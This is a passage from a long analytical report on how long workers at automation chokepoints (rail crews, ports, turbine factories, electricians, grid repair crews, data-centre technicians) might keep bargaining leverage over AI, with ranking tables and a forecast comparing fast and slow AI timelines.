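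A 1967 US Supreme Court case suggests that employers can sometimes eliminate strikers' jobs. The court said that employers must take strikers back unless they have "legitimate and substantial business justifications", and it mentioned eliminating a job to improve efficiency as a possible justification. Appeals courts have since let employers close strikers' posts for economic reasons. But another appeals court found that an employer who secretly hired permanent replacements had the illegal aim of breaking the union.

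Gantt proposes that courts should presume automation is retaliation if it begins during a strike. The employer would then have to prove a legitimate reason, such as better technology that made machines cheaper than new staff. If the employer argued that the strike proved people were expensive, it would have to show how the strike had raised its costs.

This rule would give some protection against employers who suddenly decide to install software already on the market, but little against those who prepare. A company that already had a dated plan for unmanned plants, as Samsung did before its dispute, could show that it had chosen automation for other reasons. The rule could even encourage employers to automate before a contract expires, when the presumption would not apply. Contract terms that restrict the technology, such as the dockworkers' limits on remote cranes, apply regardless of the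 employer's motive.

### Two people on every train

American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size until 2024. The Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court, recounts the history of the current rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
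|---|---|
| July 2013 | A train with a one-person crew derails in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and 47 people die |
| March 2016 | The Federal Railroad Administration proposes a two-person minimum |
| May 2019 | The agency withdraws the proposal and tries to stop states from setting their own minimums |
| February 2021 | A court cancels the withdrawal |
| April 2024 | The agency adopts a two-person rule, with exceptions |
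| August 2026 | The Eleventh Circuit upholds the rule by two votes to one |

The evidence for the rule is disputed. In 2019 the agency said its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes the same objection, and the dissenting judge called the rule arbitrary, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The majority asked only whether the agency had considered the evidence and reasonably explained its choice, so it did not have to decide which crew size was safer.

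Joe Biden's administration adopted the rule and Donald Trump's defended it in court, although the same agency had withdrawn the earlier proposal in Trump's first term. The train drivers' union BLET congratulated the Trump administration for defending the rule. More than 98 per cent of about 13,500 public comments supported it, but unions can organise their members to comment, so this is better evidence of union strength than of public opinion.

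The rule also allows exceptions. A large railway can apply to run trains with one person if it shows that this would be at least as safe as using two, and the agency normally decides within 120 days. Smaller railways can often give notice instead of applying if they carry no hazardous materials. Remote-controlled trains are exempt. If automation makes the second person unnecessary for safety, the agency can approve smaller crews without repealing the rule.

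### Jobs, licences and signatures

A law that requires human workers does not always give them leverage. Oregon banned drivers from filling their own cars in 1951 and lifted most of the ban only in 2023, decades after self-service pumps were normal in other states. The law kept attendants employed, but a station could train a new one in a day. Train drivers need federal certification, so a railway cannot replace striking drivers with uncertified people. Licensing makes workers scarce as well as necessary, at least until the government changes the requirements or licenses machines to do the work.

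Laws that require human approval may protect very few jobs. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional, rather than AI alone, to decide whether a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary. If a reviewer used to spend 20 minutes on each case and now spends two minutes checking a draft written by software, the insurer needs a tenth as many reviewers for the same number of cases. Like the controllers of driverless mine trucks, the remaining reviewers could each delay more work but would be easier to replace. If they approve almost everything the software recommends, they also have little influence over the outcome.

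### Would a state that needs workers less protect them?

Laws requiring human workers last longest when the cost to each customer is small and repeal brings no one a large gain. Oregon's drivers paid slightly more for petrol because attendants had to pump it, and many liked staying in the car. Railways had far more to gain from removing firemen, who had shovelled coal on steam engines and stayed on when diesels replaced them. Diesels outnumbered steam locomotives by the early 1950s. In 1963 a federal arbitration board, which Congress had set up to prevent a rail strike, let railways phase out most firemen's jobs on freight trains. The next year, California's voters overrode their state's crew laws so that the ruling could take effect there.

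Legal and contractual protection gave firemen roughly an extra decade and Oregon's attendants about half a century or more. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, but the firemen's case is the better guide to how long protection lasts at an expensive chokepoint. The ruling spared many long-serving firemen, so new recruits lost the most, as they did on the docks.

A government may keep laws that require human workers even when it no longer needs their work, because workers still vote and the public may trust people more than machines. Accidents like the one at Lac-Mégantic also make politicians reluctant to remove a safeguard. These reasons can weaken as fewer workers remain to vote and pay union dues, and as a long record of safe automation makes the requirement harder to defend. Countries can also require human train crews more easily than human labour in goods that other countries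 can export more cheaply, because passengers and freight cannot easily switch to a foreign railway.

Strike bans might become rarer as automation spreads. Governments stop strikes at ports and railways because the rest of the economy depends on the people who work there. If machines could run both, governments would have little reason to forbid strikes. Workers could then have a secure legal right to strike but no leverage from using it, because nobody would need their work.

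## Which human chokepoints in the AI supply chain could last longest

The AI systems that could take over ports and railways also depend on a supply chain, and people still work at every step of it. Any of these workers who are especially hard to replace may keep leverage over AI after most other people have lost theirs.

How long a group's leverage lasts depends largely on whether the group builds new capacity or keeps existing capacity running. The labour organiser Ben Carroll, writing in Jacobin (2026), cites an industry estimate that US data centres demand about 42 gigawatts (GW) of power, with another 32 GW under construction. A strike that closed every building site would delay the 32 GW, but AI would keep running in existing data centres.

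A long strike by builders would still matter while AI is growing fast. If computing capacity normally doubles every year, a six-month halt in building would leave it about 29 per cent smaller than it would have been, at least until builders catch up. Builders can therefore bargain over how fast AI spreads, though they lack the repair crews' leverage over whether it keeps running.

### Mines, chip equipment and chip plants

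Minerals are the easiest part of the chain to stockpile. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles that manufacturers use to melt silicon for wafers. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, but chipmakers had enough in stock to keep working, and the mines were producing again within weeks.

Copper miners can do more damage to the world economy than to AI. Suppose a 1 GW data centre needs 30,000 tonnes of copper. The Escondida mine in Chile produced about that much every nine days in 2024. At $9,000 a tonne, the copper would cost $270 million, a tiny part of a project costing tens of billions. If a strike doubled the price, the technology company would pay it, and makers of cars and household wiring would probably run short of copper first.

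The machines in a chip plant are much harder to do without. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its engineers install these machines in customers' plants and help maintain them, and other equipment makers do the same for their own machines. An engineer may need years of experience with one type of machine, and few people outside the manufacturer have it.

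Such engineers left some Chinese plants at short notice in October 2022, when new US export rules barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips there. US equipment makers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker. The company kept producing with its own engineers and later bought more Chinese equipment, so losing the service engineers probably slowed its expansion more than it reduced its daily output.

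A strike by service engineers would be hard to organise because they work for many companies in many countries. Equipment makers are also finding ways to send engineers less often. They can diagnose some faults remotely, and in 2024 the American company Lam Research introduced a mobile robot that does some precise maintenance on its machines.

Staff at Samsung's chip plants have already won large bonuses by threatening to strike. But AI users would not notice a strike for months, because chips spend that long in production and data centres already have the chips they run on. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, has traditionally operated without a union. Chip plants also suit robots, since the floors are flat, the air is clean and the same tasks repeat thousands of times.

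### Gas turbines and transformers

Data centres need large amounts of electricity quickly, and gas turbines are one of the few ways to supply it. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make more than three-quarters of the world's gas turbines. A large turbine weighs over 400 tons and generates between 100 and 400 megawatts.

Customers want far more gas turbines than the factories can deliver. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company's backlog of orders and reservations rose from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and that it was taking reservations for 2031. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the quarter. At that rate it would need almost ten years to clear its backlog, so the 2031 deliveries depend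 on a big increase in output.

Carroll argues that this gives the factories' workers powerful leverage over AI. The main American plants employ more than 2,500 people in Greenville, South Carolina, around 1,500 in Charlotte, North Carolina, and more than 500 in Savannah, Georgia. Several factories in the same part of the country make large transformers, which also take more than a year to deliver. Imports can't easily replace the American-made turbines, because large turbines built for Europe's 50-hertz grids don't suit America's 60-hertz grid.

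The backlog gives workers less leverage than it seems to. In most industries, a strike sends customers to a rival, but a customer who gave up on a GE Vernova turbine would join another long queue. The company would lose few orders and mostly just be paid later, perhaps minus penalties for late delivery. A month's strike would delay about 1 GW of turbines at the 2026 rate, and most of the cost would fall on technology companies and utilities that have no part in the wage negotiations.

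Buyers can also find other sources of power. Many are choosing smaller turbines based on jet engines, and some are using batteries. A strike may not stop a factory either. In 2025, 640 members of the United Auto Workers struck two GE Aerospace sites, including one that makes marine and industrial engines. The company said it had deployed other experienced employees to keep operating (WYSU, 2025).

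Carroll expects manufacturers to stay and deal with their workers because they have invested so much in their plants. This is plausible for existing plants, but a company can build its next one elsewhere. Siemens Energy stopped making gas turbines in Charlotte in 2020 and is now starting again, so the location of this work can change within a few years.

The turbine workers' biggest weakness is organisation. Carroll works for the Southern Workers Assembly, which recruits people to take jobs in strategic factories and organise their co-workers, but in May 2026 its work in power equipment was only beginning. A union has petitioned the NLRB, the US agency that runs union elections, to represent staff at GE Vernova in Schenectady, New York. Southern turbine workers have unionised before. In 1975, 730 workers at a General Electric plant near Charleston, South Carolina, voted to join the electrical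 workers' union UE. They had first contacted it in 1971, according to UE's *Fifty Years Ago, GE Workers Organized the South* (2025), so it took them four years to win the vote they needed before they could start bargaining.

Workers who make spare parts and service old turbines may keep their leverage longer than those who build new ones. According to Carroll, GE Vernova's equipment generates 55 per cent of US electricity. Power stations hold some spare parts, but without new parts and specialist crews they would eventually have to shut down turbines they could not repair.

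### Electricians and the building unions

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the US would need about 63,000 extra skilled workers to build data centres and their power supply by 2030 if the AI boom fades, and more than 140,000 if it continues. An apprenticeship takes four to five years. Training more people is difficult because instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000 a year, while an electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000.

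Employers are already paying a lot to get electricians. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025) reported on the premium in data-centre construction. By November 2026, electricians in Abilene, Texas, were moving to sites that paid at least three times as much, according to *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026), though Abilene is probably an extreme case. A widely quoted estimate that the US needs 349,000 more construction workers in 2026 covers the whole industry, so it is a poor measure of the shortage at data centres.

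Technology companies can afford such pay because electricians are a very small part of their costs. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of AI data-centre capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. If an hour costs $100 and a 1 GW site costs $40 billion, including its chips, the electricians cost $180 million, less than half of 1 per cent of the total. Tripling their pay would add $360 million. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, each week of delay costs them about $77 million, so a five-week delay would cost more than tripling the pay.

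This also means that a general shortage of electricians need not stop data centres from being built, because their builders can outbid everyone else. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that the boom is worsening shortages and raising costs for homes and other businesses.

The building unions are using their leverage to support the technology companies. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes how they have opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, tougher standards in Illinois and the end of a tax break in Virginia. Data centres provide at least half of the working hours of the electricians' union branch in the Washington area. In south-western Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' branch that had recruited no apprentices for four years is now assembling a class of more than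 200. If these unions tried to slow AI down, they would be asking their members to give up the best work in decades.

Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, may have been underestimating his members when he said that "the data centers would still be getting built" if the union refused the work. The union's own survey found that its members work on more than 90 per cent of US data-centre projects, so a united refusal would delay most of those projects for a while. But non-union contractors could eventually finish much of the work, because only about a third of workers in commercial construction belong to unions, and the share in data centres is probably similar.

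US law is another obstacle. It generally forbids unions to strike against one company to put pressure on another, and most electricians on these sites work for contractors, so a strike meant to change a technology company's AI policy would probably be illegal. Agreements that cover a whole project usually ban strikes too. Individual members can turn down a job, as an electrician says in WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, but that does not slow a project if the next person on the list accepts.

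Robots are taking over some of the repetitive work on building sites. *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*, from Data Center Frontier, describes a trial in which a robot drilled more than 90,000 holes at up to ten times the usual speed. The robot's makers said it saved about 80 weeks across ten projects. Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, reports that much larger machines are helping to build solar power for a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

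Neither robot can wire a switch room or find a fault in one. Employers may get round this by moving the work off site. A factory can wire power equipment and ship it as a finished module, much as containers moved the packing of cargo away from the docks. Electricians would still have to connect the modules, but fewer would be needed on site.

### The crews that keep the power on

A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity, and people still repair most of the equipment that delivers it. Line workers replace broken cables and poles, often in bad weather. Other crews maintain substations and power stations, where each fault may be different and a mistake can kill. Drones can inspect power lines, but no robot in general use could take over most of the repairs. Line workers train for about four years, and many belong to strong unions.

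Data centres are now competing for grid workers. Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, reports that the staffing company Kelly Services advises data centre operators to recruit from the electricity grid. This competition gives grid workers a better outside option, in Nash's terms, and leaves fewer experienced people to cover for them in a strike.

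A strike by these crews might not cause a blackout for some time, because an electricity grid can run for weeks without most of its staff. In July 2012 the New York electricity company Con Edison locked out more than 8,000 union members, and about 5,000 managers kept the system running for almost four weeks. The dispute ended when the governor stepped in as severe storms approached. The storms increased the crews' leverage because the managers probably could not have handled both widespread damage and daily operations.

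AI companies could build their own power stations to avoid depending on the grid. Carroll writes that 35 gas turbines power Elon Musk's Colossus data centre in Memphis. But those turbines also need maintenance, so the company would be replacing one group of repair workers with another, which might be smaller and have no union.

Companies can also move computing between regions much faster than a shipping company can move cargo between ports. The US has thousands of electricity companies, whose labour contracts expire at different times. Crews at one company could interrupt AI in one area, but customers elsewhere would suffer little unless other data centres were already full.

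Grid workers can't easily aim a strike at AI. If they stop repairing the network, hospitals and homes lose power too, which gives the government a strong reason to intervene. They could try limiting the strike to lines and substations that serve data centres. This would hurt the public less, but their employer could more easily cover the work with managers or contractors.

### Inside the data centre

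Data-centre technicians replace failed chips, cables and power supplies. Microsoft Research notes that failures become common as AI infrastructure grows, and that a repair can take technicians hours to days. If each AI chip has a 9 per cent chance of failing in a year, and each failure takes an eight-chip server out of service, a data centre without repairs would lose about 6 per cent of its servers in the first month and just over half in a year.

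A technicians' strike would disrupt AI already in use, but gradually, leaving managers time to deal with the worst faults. Operators could also keep spare servers switched on and move work to them when others fail. A company can train technicians for routine jobs in months, and few belong to unions.

Data centre operators are already looking for robots to do their technicians' work. Meta is testing machines that can swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut the power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). It already uses robots to move heavy racks at its sites (Sheera, *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, 2026). Microsoft is developing robots that clean and install optical fibre.

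The Meta robots are still slower than technicians. They stop to recharge, struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them, according to the technology site tbreak. One worker estimated that a robot able to swap cables reliably might take over up to 80 per cent of some workloads, though Meta has made no such forecast.

Most of these limits are easy to remove by redesigning the data centre. An owner such as Meta can put cables overhead, install automatic doors and choose connectors that a robot can grip, then use the same design at every new site. A household robot, by contrast, has to cope with whatever furniture and towels it finds, which helps explain why Figure's humanoids still failed so often in unfamiliar homes.

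Guards face similar competition. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, reports that four-legged robots now patrol some large US data centres. Covering one post around the clock takes about four full-time guards and costs roughly $220,000 a year at $25 an hour. A $300,000 robot that fully replaced them would therefore pay for itself in about 16 months, ignoring running costs. A person would still have to respond when the robot found an intruder.

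### Ranking the workers' chokepoints

The ranking below is a judgement about how long each group could keep leverage over AI. It depends mostly on whether robots can do the work and whether a strike would affect AI that is already running. Current pay and union strength count for less because they can change faster.

| Rank | Workers | When AI would feel a stoppage | Time to train a replacement | Organisation | What robots can do in 2026 |
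|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid and power-station repair crews | At the next serious fault, possibly within hours | About 4 years | Often strong | Inspect lines |
| 2 | Chip-equipment service engineers | Months later, through fewer new chips | Several years | Weak, spread across companies | Some precise maintenance |
| 3 | Data-centre electricians and pipefitters | At once on building sites, not in running AI | 4–5 years | Strong unions, but perhaps a third of workers | Drill holes and help build solar farms |
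| 4 | Chip-plant staff | Months later, through fewer new chips | Months to years | Strong but divided at Samsung, weak at TSMC | Move wafers and run most processing |
| 5 | Turbine and transformer workers | Months later, through delays to new power | Months to 4 years | Weak in the US South | Cut and weld many parts |
| 6 | Data-centre technicians | Over weeks, as failures build up | Months | Very weak | Move racks; trials of cabling and restarts |
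| 7 | Copper miners | After stocks run down, mostly outside AI | Months for drivers, longer for mechanics | Strong in Chile | Drive haul trucks |

Repair crews rank first because their work is varied and spread across thousands of sites that weren't designed for robots. AI that is already running also depends on them, so they would keep their leverage even if companies stopped building more. The most serious threat to that leverage may be AI that guides less experienced people through repairs. Employers could then train replacements in much less than four years, although safety rules and licences might slow this down.

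The order of the next three groups is much less certain. Service engineers do work that is among the hardest to copy, but they have little organisation and their customers can learn to manage without them, as Yangtze Memory did. Electricians are better organised, and a stoppage on a building site would be expensive immediately. They rank below the engineers because they depend on the building boom continuing. CSIS estimates that each gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes about 5,000 person-years to build, and almost all of that work ends when the site is finished. Electricians would rank higher if their unions also won the right to maintain the buildings.

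Chip-plant staff have more leverage in 2026 than service engineers, and probably more than anyone else in the table. They rank fourth because Samsung is already trying to run its plants without them. Turbine factories would probably be harder to automate than chip plants, but turbine workers rank lower because they would first have to organise, and the shortage that makes them important could end before they do.

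Data-centre technicians don't rank higher, despite working closest to AI itself, because their employers are the companies with the best AI, the most money and full control over the building. The miners come last mainly because AI companies can outbid other users of copper. They would place higher in a ranking of leverage over the whole economy.

### Firms, states and communities

Some chokepoints do not depend on anyone's labour. ASML controls the supply of the most advanced lithography machines because nobody else can make them. If robots built and serviced every machine, ASML's engineers would lose their leverage, but its owners and managers would keep theirs. A company's strong position can even make a strike less effective, because customers who cannot buy elsewhere will still be waiting when the strike ends.

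Governments can use such companies to put pressure on other countries. The Dutch government, encouraged by the United States, has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some chips. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later. Export controls can last as long as governments enforce them, but they encourage the targeted country to stockpile and develop its own supply.

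These controls give leverage to governments and shareholders, and ordinary people benefit only if they can influence those groups. Communities can act more directly by refusing to host data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters chose to limit data centres or declined to support them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 results were not legally binding.

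People voted this way largely out of anger over electricity bills and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so the results don't show that they wanted to slow AI down. Many might accept a site with its own power supply and cleaner equipment.

A town that refuses a data centre can't stop the company from building in another, and the US has more than 19,000 towns and cities. Statewide action is harder to avoid. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* reports that New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in July, and that a few weeks later the governor of Texas paused new grid connections pending a state audit. It also cites a poll in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July. Even a national ban would leave companies free to build abroad,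 though they would need power, chips and permission there too.

Automation doesn't make a community's consent easier to replace, which gives communities an advantage over every group in the table. A town could still refuse a data centre that robots would build and run. But it can do so only while higher levels of government let it decide, and it has much less influence once the site is open. Several of the November measures would stop only large data centres or only new ones.

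Building workers and communities both have leverage over new data centre capacity, but so far they have mostly used it against each other. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) reports that unions from California to New Jersey are supporting data centres in disputes over state rules. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a split in the country's largest union federation between the building trades and members who expect AI to take their jobs. Jacobin suggests that public opposition puts the building unions in a good position to demand job protection and a share of the profits. A technology company that needs union members to speak for it at a council meeting has a reason to listen to their demands, even if it could eventually find other people to do the wiring.

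## How many years human leverage might last

How long human leverage lasts depends on how fast robots improve, how fast factories can make them, and how long contracts and laws hold. Nobody knows any of these well, so the forecast below is an illustration. It adds up guesses about them for chip plant technicians, dockworkers and data-centre electricians. The assumptions are stated, so readers who disagree with one can change the number and redo the sum.

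### The forecast as a sum

For this purpose, a group's leverage ends when its employer could keep working through a long strike without the group. The number of years until then is

years left = A + B + C − ½B

- A is the number of years until a machine can do the work reliably in a real workplace, at a price employers will pay.
- B is the time it takes to build and install enough of those machines.
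- C is any further delay from contracts and law. A ban that lapses before a usable machine exists adds nothing.
- The last term allows for anticipation, because workers lose power before their employer has replaced all of them.

Suppose a company automates eight identical port terminals, one a year. After four years, it could wait out a strike by sending half its traffic through the automated terminals and having managers move some of the rest. That is the reason for subtracting half of B, though the right fraction could easily be a quarter or three-quarters.

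Expected automation can also help workers for a while. An employer that plans to replace its technicians in two years may agree to a large raise to avoid a strike, since it will pay the higher wages only until then, but it will be much less willing to guarantee their jobs.

### The fast view

The fast view comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

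Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their different extrapolations from that figure put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

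These forecasts have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member's median date for fully automated coding had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had changed little. Less than three months later they shortened them sharply, because a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model.

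Other writers accept part of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for automated AI research, but only moderately supports the idea that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies would have to collect, and the METR report contains no evidence about how long that would take.

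Tadepalli's objection matters most for dockworkers and electricians, because even AI that could do all white-collar work might be unable to wire a switch room. However, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI capable of every remote job could also operate a robot. People have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, he writes, so the main thing missing has been a cheap controller. But humanoid robots from the company Figure still failed in 44 per cent of their trials at simple chores in unfamiliar homes. The fast figures below therefore assume that reliable physical skill arrives in tidy workplaces up to two years after AI can do white-collar work, and on building sites one to four years after.

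### The slow view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could transform society as much as electricity did, but over decades. They reason that a new method changes the economy only after developers have turned it into products and organisations have rearranged their work around those products.

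Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could put each version on the road and learn from it. AI could master chess in hours by playing against itself, but it can't practise repairs on a live power supply that way.

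Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this view as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit the pace of change. Narayanan says many software teams now have AI write almost all their code and still need engineers. He expects the same in other fields, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work in between.

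Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. The fast forecasters expect something close to that in 2027, so much of the disagreement could be settled soon. The rest is about what happens afterwards, since Narayanan also says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

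The view that automation will spread slowly has good historical support for chokepoints that depend on physical infrastructure. A port has to rebuild its yard to install automated cranes, much as factories had to rebuild to use electric motors. The support is weaker for work that needs only new software, which companies can copy to every site in a day.

### How fast factories could make robots

Even if a robot could do any job, factories would still have to build it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. An estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 in the third quarter of 2026 alone fits that pace. Denain and Rivière doubt this growth will last, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for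 research or marketing.

They then imagined that robots become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand for them is almost unlimited. Output would be about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

New factories are the first constraint. Companies can build one in six to nine months in China if money is no object, but usually need two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

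The second constraint is reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into strong, slow movement at a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. Current supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used these reducers. Suppliers already plan to expand, and reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so this limit should rise.

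Binder looks further ahead, to an economy in which machines do all the work. He uses official tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself, and finds that output could double about every year. Growth would be slower at the start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

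Binder's robot figures are higher partly because he assumes that AI can already do all human work, whereas Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Binder discussed his calculations on the research group Forethought's podcast, in the episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). A comment posted with a copy of the episode fairly objects that the calculations show such growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. AI that does all of Anthropic's research in 2027 would not be enough to cause Binder's boom.

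A shortage of robots would do little to protect bottleneck workers. If output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million at the end of 2030, factories would make about 3 million in those three years. A robot working day and night at human speed puts in as many hours as four full-time workers, so 3 million robots could replace at most about 12 million people, less than 1 per cent of the billions who do physical work. But only 35,000 robots could replace the 140,000 extra skilled workers that US data centres may need by 2030.

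Data-centre builders could also outbid almost anyone for those robots. At Binder's example price of $30,000, a robot that replaced electricians costing $100 an hour would pay for itself in under two weeks. Scarce robots would go first to the jobs where stoppages or high wages cost employers most, so cleaners and farm workers might keep their jobs longer than electricians.

### Three groups under two views

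The years in the table start from December 2026. The low totals combine all the low figures and the high totals combine all the high ones, so totals near either end of the range are less likely than those in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given dates for these trades, so the slow figures are an attempt to turn "decades" into numbers.

| Group | View | A: machine can do the work | B: build and install | C: contracts and law | Years left | Leverage ends |
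|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant technicians | Fast | 1–3 | 2–4 | 0–1 | 2–6 | 2028–2032 |
| | Slow | 8–20 | 6–12 | 0–3 | 11–29 | 2037–2055 |
| Dockworkers | Fast | 1–3 | 4–6 | 0–7 | 3–13 | 2029–2039 |
| | Slow | 5–15 | 10–20 | 0–12 | 10–37 | 2036–2063 |
| Data-centre electricians | Fast | 2–5 | 2–4 | 0–3 | 3–10 | 2029–2036 |
| | Slow | 15–30 | 8–16 | 2–8 | 21–46 | 2047–2072 |

Chip plant technicians work in clean, orderly buildings that suit robots, and machines already do most of the processing. Contracts and laws do little to prolong the technicians' leverage because a chipmaker can usually build its next plant somewhere with fewer restrictions. Samsung aims to run plants without people by 2030. That date is in the middle of the fast range and seven years before the earliest date in the slow range, so Samsung's progress will help show which view is closer.

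Machines already exist for most of dockworkers' crane work, but people still have to repair the machines and secure containers on ships. Installation is slow because ports have to keep handling cargo while they rebuild, and one US operator needed ten years. C is zero on the West Coast, where employers already have the right to automate. The fast view's figure of seven years is based on the assumption that East Coast dockworkers keep their ban on full automation through one more six-year contract after 2030. The slow view's figure of 12 years is based on the assumption that they still have a ban when a usable machine arrives and keep it for two more six-year contracts. If the machine arrived at the end of 2041, the ban would have to last until the end of 2053. Both figures are generous because the present contract lets employers introduce machines that still involve people.

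Electricians have the most varied work of the three groups, so A is largest for them. Robots that wire buildings would not need a rebuilt port or factory, which keeps B fairly short. C allows for licences, building codes and the time inspectors would take to trust a robot's wiring. The forecast covers only how soon employers could replace electricians, who will lose much of their leverage over AI anyway if the building boom ends first.

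### Which assumption matters most

The date when a machine can do the work makes the largest difference. Using the middle of each range, the next table shows how many years each input adds when it changes from the fast view's figure to the slow view's.

| Group | Machine can do the work | Building and installing, after the subtraction | Contracts and law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant technicians | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
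| Dockworkers | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Data-centre electricians | 19 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 27 |

Capability accounts for about 70 to 75 per cent of the difference for technicians and electricians, and about half for dockworkers. The fast forecasters also changed their minds about this input a great deal in 2026. Binder reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy. He says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" by comparison. But the split depends partly on how A and B are defined. A includes the time companies need to make a machine reliable in real workplaces, and B would matter much more if that time counted as installation instead.

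Contracts matter most if AI improves quickly, because a six-year agreement lasts six years however capable AI becomes. Under the fast view, C accounts for seven of the ten years between the low and high totals for dockworkers. In the middle of the fast ranges, dockworkers keep their leverage for 8 years and electricians for 6.5. In the middle of the slow ranges, electricians keep theirs for 33.5 years and dockworkers for 23.5, because the difficulty of the work then protects people for longer than any contract is likely to.

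Averaging the two views would be a mistake. With equal weight on each, the estimate for when electricians lose their leverage might be 20 years, which falls in the gap between the fast range and the slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the fast one. A union that planned for the average could be more than a decade late if the fast view is right, or give up something valuable more than a decade too early if the slow view is right.

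### What past cases can't settle

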